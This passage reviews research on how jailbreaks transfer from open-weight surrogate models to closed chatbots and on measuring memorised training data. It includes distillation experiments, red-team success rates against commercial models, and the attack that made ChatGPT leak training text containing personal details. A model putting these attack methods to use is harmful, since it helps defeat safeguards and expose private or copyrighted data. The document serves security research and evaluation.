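The image experiments suggest that transfer depends on similarity, but Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar". Angell and colleagues used such a definition in their study of 20 open-weight models, later published as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026). The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 500 million to 70 billion parameters.

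The researchers applied 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. They collected ten answers to each input from every model, just over two million in total, and used another model to score each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). They called the average of the ten scores the jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success.

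Suppose one jailbreak scores 0.8 once and 0 nine times. Its strength is 0.08, but its success is 0.8. Another scores 0.6 every time, so its strength and success are both 0.6. The researchers counted a jailbreak as working on the target if its success was at least 0.5. Both would pass, although the first would give a user a harmful answer in only about one try in ten.

To study transfer, the researchers asked whether a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on another (the target). The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs of source and target. For each pair, the researchers calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen input that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that failed on the target. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1. They then averaged the results for the two directions,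 which left 190 values, one for each pair of models.

A high AUROC means that experiments on the open model are a good guide to which attacks will work best on the target, but it doesn't measure how often attacks transfer. If only 20 of the 10,329 inputs succeeded against the target, and those were the 20 strongest on the open model, the AUROC would be a perfect 1 even though the target resisted 99.8% of the inputs.

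Averaging the two directions also hides a difference between them. Ball and colleagues found that texts made for Llama-3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on a Qwen model than texts made for Qwen worked on Llama. A researcher who uses a lightly protected open model to study a heavily protected commercial one is working in the direction in which attacks carried over less well.

The measure of similarity looks at how models group ordinary, harmless requests. Take four of them: a bread recipe, a soup recipe, a question about mortgages and a question about pensions. For each request, find the one that the model represents most similarly:

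| Request | Nearest in model A | Nearest in model B | Nearest in model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | Soup | Soup | Mortgages |
| Soup | Bread | Bread | Pensions |
| Mortgages | Pensions | Pensions | Bread |
| Pensions | Mortgages | Bread | Soup |

Models A and B have five different links between them and share three, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Models A and C share none, perhaps because model C groups requests by length instead of subject, so their similarity is 0. In the real calculation, with 10,000 requests and 100 neighbours for each, two models would share about one neighbour in 100 by chance.

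Highly similar pairs never had a low AUROC, but in the talk Angell called the correlation loose. Pairs from the same family tended to be the most similar, so some of the correlation may reflect common ancestry.

An audience member raised a more serious objection. A Llama model just before refusal training and the same model just after it would represent harmless requests in almost the same way, but only the later one would refuse harmful requests. Angell replied that harmless requests are a harder test of the hypothesis, so it is more impressive if similarity on them predicts transfer at all. This is a fair defence of the general finding, but the objection still applies to any particular pair of models. The measure can miss differences in safety training, which is where Meade and colleagues found the largest differences in resistance.

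The published version also reports that jailbreaks that give the model a persona transferred far more often than those that disguise the request with a cipher. Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that natural-language attacks exploit something the models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. A simpler possible explanation, which Angell mentioned in another context during the talk, is that a model may fail to understand a heavily disguised request and so give a useless answer whether or not its safeguards worked.

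### Making two models more alike

The correlation could have other causes, so the stronger evidence is Angell and colleagues' distillation experiment, which trained a student model on a teacher's harmless answers. The experiment is close to the test Zou and colleagues had proposed, except that all the teachers were open-weight models.

The largest gain was from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models in that pair agreed on about 44 of every 100 neighbours before training and 59 afterwards. The other two pairs gained between 0.10 and 0.12, and in all three most of the change came early in training. Transfer to the teacher rose both for the fixed set of published jailbreaks and for new ones that the researchers made specifically for the student.

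The improvement was modest for the smaller models, and Angell described some of the gains as marginal. The gains were larger for the biggest pair, a teacher with 27 billion parameters and a student with 14 billion. Angell thinks the student's size probably matters more than the teacher's, but the experiment cannot separate these effects because its three pairs differ in both sizes and in model family.

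The result makes the 2023 guess about Vicuna more credible. If training one model on another's harmless answers is enough to help attacks transfer from the first to the second, then Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations, could well have been an unusually good source of attacks on GPT-3.5.

However, training only on the teacher's harmless answers made the student stop refusing harmful requests, so the researchers added examples of the student refusing plainly harmful ones. The student therefore changed for two reasons. Comparing it with a second student, trained on the same refusals but on its own harmless answers instead of the teacher's, would show how much of the effect came from the teacher.

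Distillation may also pass on resistance. One well-known jailbreak worked very well on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a strength of almost 0.9, but poorly on its teacher, a Llama model. After distillation, the Qwen model began to refuse it. When an audience member asked whether Qwen had learned this from Llama or whether any further training would have had the same effect, Angell said there wasn't enough evidence to tell. Angell presented the case as a single interesting example, not a general result.

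Meade and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on example answers teaches a model to refuse but does little to help it resist attacks. A distilled model may therefore copy its teacher's ordinary behaviour, and some of its weaknesses, without the resistance the teacher gained from preference training. If so, tests on such a surrogate would exaggerate how vulnerable the teacher is.

### Whether this settles the matter for closed models

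Results among open models show that attacks can transfer and help explain when they do. They can't establish how often attacks will transfer to a particular commercial system, and the studies with the best experimental designs mostly don't address this. Meade and colleagues put their results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in an appendix and drew few conclusions from them. They explain that OpenAI might have fixed the models against these attacks without announcing it, and that outsiders don't know what filters or hidden instructions a company adds to a hosted model.

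*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers should test many variants of each jailbreak, but it covers only open-weight models because testing that many through commercial APIs would have cost too much. Researchers who test commercial models also risk losing their accounts. Angell knows people working on jailbreaks who have received emails from leading AI companies asking what they were trying to do.

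Some researchers have measured transfer to closed models anyway. *TAO-Attack* (2026) ran a newer version of the gradient search on Vicuna and tried the result on four closed models. The attack succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. This pattern fits the theory that attacks transfer because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the oldest of the four and may simply have been the least protected. All four are now several generations old, so the experiment is more useful for understanding the 2023 results than for judging current products.

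More recent targets appear in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026). It compares seven methods, all using the open-weight Qwen3-8B as the surrogate, against two closed models that reason step by step before answering:

| Closed target | Lowest transfer rate | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 2.0% | 23.3% | 64.0% |
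| Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.7% | 27.3% | 71.3% |

The lowest rate on both targets belongs to the 2023 method. The highest belongs to the paper's own.

Each row compares methods on the same source and target, so the similarity between those two models can't explain why one method transferred about 30 times as often as another. Similarity is therefore at most part of the explanation for transfer, and a low rate for one attack is weak evidence of how often another will transfer. The methods also ranked in almost the same order on both targets, even though different companies built the two models. It seems that some attacks exploit weaknesses common to several models, while others depend more on the surrogate.

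The researchers reused jailbreaks that had already succeeded on Qwen3-8B, so these rates measure how well successful attacks carried over, not how likely an attacker starting from nothing would be to succeed. Results from two 2025 targets are also weak evidence about the best-protected systems of late 2026.

Comparing success rates from different papers is riskier still. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the results in several ways. Attacks that put the request into a language with little training data had an average success rate of 96.0% when the researchers looked only for keywords, but 2.7% when another model judged the answers using stricter instructions. Most of the answers were of no use to an attacker, even though they were not refusals.

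The number of attempts matters just as much. Nguyen and colleagues also sent harmful requests with no jailbreak and collected 100 answers to each, and the stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two of the attacks. Angell and colleagues collected ten answers per input, more than most studies do, but Angell now considers ten far too few to catch rare failures. A transfer rate means little unless researchers also report how they judged the answers and how many they collected.

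Direct tests on commercial models don't depend on attacks carrying over from open models, and their results vary widely even within one company. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges found the answer harmful. A single-try persuasion attack without feedback succeeded on 0.42% of attempts against Claude Fable 5, 3.00% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% against Claude Fable 5.1. The rate for Fable 5.1 is about 18 times the rate for Fable 5, although their names suggest successive versions of one model. Given such a gap between two models from the same company, an open model from a different developer is unlikely to predict the rate for either.

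The same study suggests that transfer is only part of the risk to commercial systems. Persuasion attacks and attacks that adjust to the target's replies together made up 94% of the confirmed jailbreaks against Opus 4.8 and 97% of those against Fable 5. An attacker who can adjust in this way has less need of a surrogate. These shares partly reflect how often the researchers tried each type of attack, so they don't show how real attackers behave.

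There is some evidence that closed systems share weaknesses. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, experts combined known techniques without tailoring them to any one model or subject. Some of the techniques worked on most of the closed systems and subjects they tried, while others worked only on particular ones. Researchers have found the same mixed pattern among open models. This makes it harder to argue that transfer is peculiar to small or poorly trained models, but it doesn't show whether researchers could have used an open model to identify in advance which techniques would work.

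A surrogate is most useful when a company has built its product by fine-tuning an open-weight model, because the product inherits many of that model's weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (2025) examined several models fine-tuned from the same Llama-2 chat model. Using only the original model's internal activity, it predicted whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version it had not used to develop the prediction method, with an accuracy of around 75% or higher. Even if the company keeps its own weights secret, anyone who knows which open model the product is based on can download that model, which is a much better surrogate than any available for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

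## Memorised training data: definitions and how it is measured

Memorisation arises in pretraining, which differs less between companies than the later training that produces refusal. Memorisation is therefore a better candidate for a shared vulnerability, but it is hard to measure because a model that writes fluent English will sometimes produce a sentence that exists elsewhere without having memorised it. In November 2026, *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* still listed distinguishing memorisation from generalisation as an important research problem.

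### What the terms mean

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which is a property of a model's weights, from training-data extraction, which is a property of its outputs. People often confuse the two, but a model can have memorised a text that nobody manages to extract. Nobody can read a text directly from the weights, so researchers usually measure memorisation by trying to get the model to reproduce the text. A. Feder Cooper also co-wrote most of the measurement studies described below.

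To see how the main terms differ, suppose a newspaper printed a reader's 100-token letter, and the letter is in a model's training data.

| Term | What it means for the letter |
|---|---|
| Memorisation | The weights encode this particular letter, so the model gives its wording an unusually high probability |
| Discoverable memorisation | Given the first 50 tokens, the model continues with the other 50 |
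| Extractable memorisation | Someone without access to the training data can find an input that makes the model produce the letter |
| Probabilistic measurement | Given the first 50 tokens, the model produces the other 50 in, say, 16% of attempts |
| Membership inference | Someone who has the letter tries to work out whether it was in the training data |

The letter can meet some of these definitions and not others. If it was in the training data but left no trace in the weights, a perfect membership test would still identify it as training data, even though the model hasn't memorised it. If the model reproduces the rest of the letter only when given its exact opening, the letter is discoverably memorised, but someone who doesn't know the opening may never extract it.

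Developers usually report discoverable memorisation when they release a model. It is easy to measure, but the tester starts with half of the text, so it is a better measure of what the model has stored than of what an outsider could steal. The broader definition of extractable memorisation comes from Nasr and colleagues, who extracted training text from ChatGPT in 2023.

### Why verbatim output alone proves nothing

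A chatbot will usually repeat a sentence when asked to. If the sentence comes from a famous novel in its training data, the chatbot's output will match that data word for word, but only because it copied the sentence from the request.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B, a fully open model, to repeat 3,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 3,000 from entries written after its training ended. It repeated 70.1% of the first group exactly and 70.6% of the second. The model can't have memorised the second group, so the similar rate for the first group is not evidence of memorisation. Researchers who tested only the first group could have mistaken that rate for successful extraction of memorised text.

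Published methods for detecting memorisation can give a positive result for text the model never saw in training. One method counts a text as memorised if a computer search can find an input, shorter than the text, that makes the model produce it. Using a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues succeeded with a well-known line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's release. Success with the Gretzky line therefore isn't evidence that Llama 2 memorised it, though it may well have.

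Very short matches are another source of error. Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, as evidence of memorisation. Cooper's 2026 critique concerns *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned models, including two closed ones, could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. That figure counts every run of five or more matching words. Each prompt also contained a detailed summary of an excerpt from the book, and the model generated 100 outputs for each excerpt, producing roughly 100 times as much text as the book contains. Under those conditions, a phrase such as "two cups on the table" could easily turn up by coincidence.

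Cooper accepts that the paper also found some unbroken matches hundreds of words long, and thinks it plausible that fine-tuning can reveal a lot of memorised text. The dispute is about the headline figure of 85–90%. The paper didn't run the same procedure on books the models had never seen, so nobody can tell how much of that figure is coincidence.

### What open models supply

An open-weight model gives researchers the exact probability of every token. The probability that the model will continue a given opening with one particular text is the product of the probabilities of that text's tokens, each calculated from everything before it:

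P(text) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences per token become large over a passage. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.61. At 0.9 per token, it falls to about 0.005, and at 0.5, to less than one in a quadrillion. For a 50-token passage to have a one-in-a-thousand chance, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be about 0.87. Ordinary prose is rarely that predictable, so a match is good evidence of memorisation only if it is long.

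Researchers with the weights can calculate a model's chance of producing a known passage without generating any text. They run the passage through the model once and read off the probabilities. Users of an API that doesn't supply these probabilities have to make repeated requests and count the matches. If a passage has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing on each attempt, they would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

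The usual test for discoverable memorisation takes the model's most likely token at every step and checks whether the result matches the training data, rather than using the overall probability of the continuation. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can miss memorised text, using a passage from the training data of Pythia 12B. Given the first 50 tokens, the model's top choice was correct for the next 36. The correct 37th token was only its second choice, so the test took the wrong token and the output never returned to the passage. If the model had chosen the correct token, its top choice would have been correct for all the remaining ones. The model had a 16.2% chance of generating the full continuation, yet the test would have recorded that it couldn't reproduce it.

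If a passage has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the Pythia passage, ten attempts would give a chance of about 83%. To check the formula, Hayes and colleagues calculated the probabilities for 250 Wikipedia passages and compared them with the results when Pythia 6.9B generated 1,000 continuations of each, and the two agreed. The probability depends on how the software picks tokens, so a figure from one set-up may not apply to another.

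Requiring an exact match still misses copies that differ by a comma or a word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts these near-copies too. Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of continuing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, and adding just two nearly identical versions raised the total to 35.8%. There are too many near-copies to add up, since changing at most two tokens out of 50 gives more than a trillion possibilities. The method therefore searches for the most probable ones and reports the sum of their probabilities as a minimum. On Wikipedia text, including near-copies raised the share of passages that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce from 1.42% to 2.57%.

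With a fully open model, researchers can also search the training data to count how often a passage appeared and to check that a supposedly new passage isn't an altered copy of an older one. Without the data, they have to rely on dates, the developer's public statements or leaks about what data it used.

### Two hundred books and 14 models

The most detailed study of individual works is by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books that several developers, including Meta, are known to have used for training. They chose half the books at random. The rest included popular and obscure titles, and works by authors who had sued Meta.

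The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At every position, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%, then worked out how much of the book these passages covered.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The most striking exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, at thresholds stricter than 0.1%. All three models had trained on Books3.

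| Model | Book | Share of book with probability of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
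| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from the whole of Books3, so an average alone would have hidden the findings above.

The method supplies the correct preceding text at every step, so high coverage doesn't by itself mean that anyone can extract a whole book. The researchers therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* from only the first few words of its first chapter. With some help from their program at chapter breaks, Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers describe this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

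The study also tested its method where memorisation should have been impossible. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that didn't train on whole copyrighted books, reproduced nothing unique to *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, but it reproduced famous quotations in the book, including passages from the King James Bible, which it had probably seen elsewhere. In *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after Llama 3.1's training, only the copyright notice and popular quotations came near the 0.1% threshold. The threshold is therefore very cautious, and the study almost certainly undercounts memorisation.

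The results also depend on the length of the prompt. When Llama 3.1 70B was given 50 tokens of context, the test measured about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* as memorised. With 800 tokens, the figure rose to nearly 80%. A low figure may therefore only reflect a prompt that was too short.

The differences between models matter most to anyone using an open model as a surrogate. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, while the similarly sized DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B had memorised 3.9% and 5.8%. Newer Llama models had usually memorised more than older ones of the same size. Finding that one model has memorised a particular book is therefore weak evidence that a commercial model has too. The evidence is stronger for widely copied passages. The seven largest models, from several developers, had all memorised the same famous quotations from *Beloved*, probably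 because these appear on many websites.

Pythia, the only fully open model in the table, had memorised almost nothing of a book that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce. Fully open models are the easiest to study, but they may be poor guides to how much a large commercial model has memorised.

### A test with matched controls

The book study set its threshold at 0.1% because that seemed safely high. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues replace this judgement with a calculation. They check whether the model gives each text a higher probability than would be expected from matched controls, which are similar texts that the model can't have seen.

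Call the text s and the N controls W₁ to W_N. The score of a text is normally the probability that the model will produce it from a given opening. The p-value of s is:

p(s) = (1 + |{i : score(Wᵢ) ≥ score(s)}|) / (N + 1)

The numerator is one more than the number of controls that score at least as high as the text. If there are 99 controls and the text outscores all of them, its p-value is (1 + 0)/100 = 0.01. If four of the controls scored at least as high as the text, the p-value would be (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05.

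If the text were just another one the model had never seen, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come first only 1% of the time. With 99 controls, no text can have a p-value below 0.01, however high its score, so researchers need more controls to support a stronger claim.

A p-value of 0.01 means that a text the model has never seen would score at least this high about 1% of the time, not that there is a 99% chance the model memorised the text. For example, a model might have memorised 100 of 10,000 tested texts, all with very high scores, and never seen the rest. At a cut-off of 0.01, the test would correctly flag the 100 but would also flag about 99 of the other 9,900, so roughly half of the flagged texts would not be memorised. A text that fails the test may still be memorised, because a different opening might have led the model to reproduce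 it.

The calculation is valid only if the controls resemble the text in everything that affects its score except whether the model was trained on it. Suitable controls solve the "repeat after me" problem without a special rule, because the instruction raises their scores as much as those of the training texts.

#### Ten tokens against fifty

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the model's training data ends, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the original.

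| Length of continuation | Training texts reproduced | Controls reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

(The control rates for 10 and 50 tokens include the extra 1 in the formula, so they are very slightly higher than the raw counts.)

At ten tokens, the control rate was about 24% of the training rate (1.84/7.54), so about 24% of the apparent successes were false positives. A false positive here is a passage that was in the training data but that the model would have completed correctly even if it had never seen it. The comparison doesn't show which passages these are.

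At 50 tokens, the model reproduced only one control, which turned out to contain text from before the cut-off. The usual 50-token minimum therefore works well, at least for this model and Wikipedia.

Long passages also give stronger evidence when researchers use exact probabilities instead of a single output. Cooper and colleagues set the threshold so that only about one unseen text in 1,000 would pass by chance. Because many short endings are easy to guess, a ten-token continuation needed a probability above 95% to pass, while a 50-token one needed only about nine in a million. After subtracting the expected false positives, they could attribute 1.06% of the ten-token continuations and 2.64% of the 50-token ones to memorisation.

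Finding clean controls was difficult even with the full training data available. Twelve of the 5,000 controls contained older text, and removing them raised the measured memorisation rate at the strictest threshold from 0.44% to 3.06%. Such contamination makes the test underestimate memorisation, but poorly matched controls can make it overestimate memorisation if they are naturally less predictable than the training texts.

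Some researchers have reported that models can complete texts word for word without having trained on them, and conclude that verbatim output is unreliable evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues reply that these studies didn't remove near-copies of training texts from the material they treated as new. For example, a model that completes a slightly altered passage from the US Constitution has probably memorised the Constitution.

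#### Memorised, but out of reach

For whole books, the researchers compared each with a later book by the same author. For example, they compared Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1's training data, with his 2025 novel, which was not. They removed quotations of older works from the later book, then used the highest probability of any remaining passage as the threshold for the earlier one. Across four such pairs, the thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹.

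By this standard, the model had memorised more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and a little under a third of Coates's book (31.3%). It showed practically no evidence of having memorised the fourth book, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*. These figures don't carry the statistical guarantee of the Wikipedia test, because overlapping passages from one book aren't independent samples. However, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed when the researchers made the threshold 100,000 times higher, so the result doesn't depend on borderline cases.

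Nobody could extract most of this text by prompting the model repeatedly. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. The researchers calculated that 100,000 attempts per passage could recover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. They therefore propose calling a text extractably memorised only if it passes the comparison with controls and someone could obtain it within a realistic number of attempts.

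This distinction limits what outsiders can learn about closed models. Without access to the weights, they can compare a model's outputs for training texts with its outputs for later texts, and so find memorised text that appears fairly often. They can't count outputs to detect a passage that the model generates with a probability of 10⁻²¹. Researchers can use an open model to show that large models generally contain such faint traces of memorised text, but not to identify which books those traces come from in a particular commercial model.

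### Membership inference

The test with matched controls, which compares many texts on one model, is a form of membership inference because a text that passes was probably in the training data. The best-known membership inference methods instead compare one text across many models, some trained on it and some not. If the model under investigation responds to the text more like the models trained on it, the text was probably in its training data too.

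Training all those extra models takes a lot of compute, so most research on large language models has used less demanding methods, which have often done little better than chance. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the strongest methods on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, training comparison models on more than 20 billion tokens. The method could succeed, but in practical settings its AUC (the same measure as the AUROC used for jailbreak transfer) stayed below 0.7. This means that, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the method would give the training text the higher score less than 70% of the time.

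An average like this can hide a few texts that the method identifies with confidence, so researchers also measure how many training texts it finds while wrongly flagging very few others. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone trying to prove that a company trained on a particular document. Outsiders can't train hundreds of near-copies of a commercial model, because they don't have its data or its training method. The largest model in the experiment was also small by current standards.

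If a model reproduces a long text, that is usually stronger evidence than membership inference that the text was in its training data, but this works only for the minority of texts that the model has memorised well enough. Hayes and colleagues found that the relationship between membership inference success and other privacy measures is less straightforward than earlier work had suggested, so a good score on one measure shouldn't be used as a substitute for testing the others.

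### How often models reproduce training text unprovoked

All these tests are designed to elicit memorised text. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, asked how often models produce it when nobody is trying to extract it. They call this a model's propensity, as opposed to its capability.

They could use only fully open models, because an unprovoked output might match anything in the training data. In a normal test, researchers know which passage they are looking for, but here they had to search the entire training set for every output. For one of the models, this required a 52-terabyte index. They tested OLMo 3 32B, a 7-billion-parameter model called Comma, and a version of Comma trained further, mostly on Danish text.

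The researchers compared four kinds of ordinary input with the openings of real training documents, generating 10,000 outputs for each kind with each combination of model and training set. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data:

| Input | Range across models and training sets |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences on subjects close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
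| No text at all | 1.9–41.4% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |

Ordinary sentences thus produced far less training text than deliberate attempts did. But with no input, or just one common word, the models often reproduced as much as they did when given the opening of a training document, and sometimes more. To compare the two, Barmina and colleagues divide the unprovoked rate by the sum of both rates:

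propensity = unprovoked rate / (unprovoked rate + provoked rate)

A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. For OLMo 3 with no input, the score was 41.4/(41.4 + 9.0), or about 0.82. The score does not measure how much a model reproduces overall, since rates of 0.4% and 0.1% would give 0.8.

Most of the long matches that appeared without a prompt were harmless. Of 100 the researchers inspected for OLMo 3, 72 were code or coding exercises, and about half of Comma's were licences and code. Such text is easier to memorise because it appears many times in the training data. But repetition didn't explain all the matches. When the researchers counted only passages that appeared once in Comma's training data, 6.6% of its outputs without a prompt still contained one, compared with 5.1% when it was prompted with the opening of a training document.

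When the models received the start of a training document, only 1.0–2.2% of their outputs continued it correctly for 50 tokens. Most of the long matches the search found came from other documents, so the standard test, which checks only the expected continuation, would have missed them. With an ordinary open-weight model, researchers would have had no way to find them.

Barmina and colleagues did not calibrate their 50-token minimum with matched controls, and their method could not detect paraphrases. Their everyday sentences were not a sample of what people really type, which may include a book's title or author. More importantly for commercial systems, all three models were base models without assistant training. The researchers warn that such training could make a model more or less likely to reproduce what it has memorised, so their rates may not apply to chatbots.

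## Leaks of training data from commercial chatbots

Assistant training can hide memorised text without removing it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed this for ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so the researchers first used models with publicly searchable training data to show that they could recognise training text in a model's output.

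### From fully open models to ChatGPT

In 2021, a study of GPT-2 confirmed only about 600 memorised passages, because the researchers had to search the web by hand for each suspicious output. Tests that gave models the openings of real training documents suggested that they memorised far more, roughly 1% of the training data. The gap meant either that outsiders' methods of extracting training data were weak, or that the methods worked but nobody could confirm it.

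Nasr and colleagues tested nine fully open models from the GPT-Neo, Pythia and RedPajama families. They gave each model fragments of ordinary text, collected a billion tokens of output and searched the model's training data for matches of at least 50 tokens. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output tokens belonged to such a match, and every model produced more than 365,000 different 50-token sequences from its training data. These results showed that the old extraction methods had been working much better than anyone could verify.

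The researchers set the minimum overlap at 50 tokens after comparing the training data with news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe. The matched controls that Cooper and colleagues used in 2026 supported the same minimum.

For one of the models, GPT-Neo 6B, the researchers could also compare the passages they recovered with the results of the standard test, which gives the model the opening of a training document. They had recovered just over a third of the passages that the standard test identified as memorised. The standard test had missed about a quarter of the passages they recovered (618 of 2,417). It is therefore a reasonable but incomplete guide to what an outsider could obtain.

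The second stage covered models with downloadable weights whose developers had not fully disclosed the training data, including Llama, Mistral, Falcon and OPT. Nasr and colleagues combined four public training collections into nine terabytes of text to stand in for the missing data. A long output that appears in this collection was very probably in the model's training data, but the model may also have memorised text that the collection lacks. The measured memorisation rates are therefore minimums, ranging from 0.031% for the smallest OPT model to 0.789% for the largest Llama.

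Using a stand-in for the training data also makes it harder to compare models. Mistral 7B had a rate of 0.515%, while the similarly sized Falcon 7B had a rate of only 0.069%. Mistral may have memorised more, or the stand-in may have had more in common with Mistral's training data. The second explanation seems less likely, because the stand-in included part of Falcon's training data, which should have raised Falcon's measured rate.

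ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) was tested last and at first looked very safe. Only 0.02% of its 50 million output tokens were part of a match, compared with 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a closed OpenAI model not trained for conversation. Nasr and colleagues describe ChatGPT as appearing about 50 times more private than earlier models, although the smallest OPT model had a rate almost as low.

The researchers then found a way to make the chatbot stop responding conversationally, which made it produce training text about 150 times as often. They recovered more than 10,000 different passages for about $200 in API fees. These included complete poems, paragraphs from novels, code and people's contact details. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained personal information that the researchers could find in their collection.

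### How far to trust the ChatGPT figures

The first stage validated the 50-token rule and the automated search, because the researchers could check each match against the real training data. That stage couldn't show how well nine terabytes of public text would substitute for OpenAI's data. To test that, Nasr and colleagues searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs. They found 150 online, but only 70 of those were in the nine-terabyte collection, so the automated count had missed more than half.

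The total amount that ChatGPT memorised is much less certain. More than 93% of the recovered passages appeared only once, which suggests that many others remained to be found. A statistical method estimated at least 1.5 million different 50-token sequences, but the researchers warn against relying on this figure. The same method needed far more data to produce a stable estimate for GPT-Neo 6B. If ChatGPT followed the same curve as GPT-Neo, the true figure would be in the hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text, but this is a large extrapolation from a much smaller open model.

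In a follow-up test, the researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered from ChatGPT, gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it supplied the rest. It did so exactly for only 3.5%, even though it had already produced every passage. The Instruct model completed 75%. Both models had evidently memorized the same text in pretraining, but conversational training had mostly stopped ChatGPT from continuing it on request.

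A developer who ran only the standard test on the finished chatbot would have wrongly concluded that it had memorised very little. OpenAI could have tested the base model from which it made both versions, but outsiders had no access to it.

Recognising the leak also required something to compare the outputs with. In early August 2023, several other people noticed the same odd behaviour in ChatGPT and posted about it, but like Nasr and colleagues at first, they didn't realise that the text came from the training data.

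Nasr and colleagues found the flaw in ChatGPT on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. They say the method was specific to ChatGPT and, as far as they know, worked on no other commercial model they tested. It also made a 7-billion-parameter Llama stop behaving normally, but that model didn't produce training data. A researcher using that Llama as a surrogate for ChatGPT would have missed the flaw.

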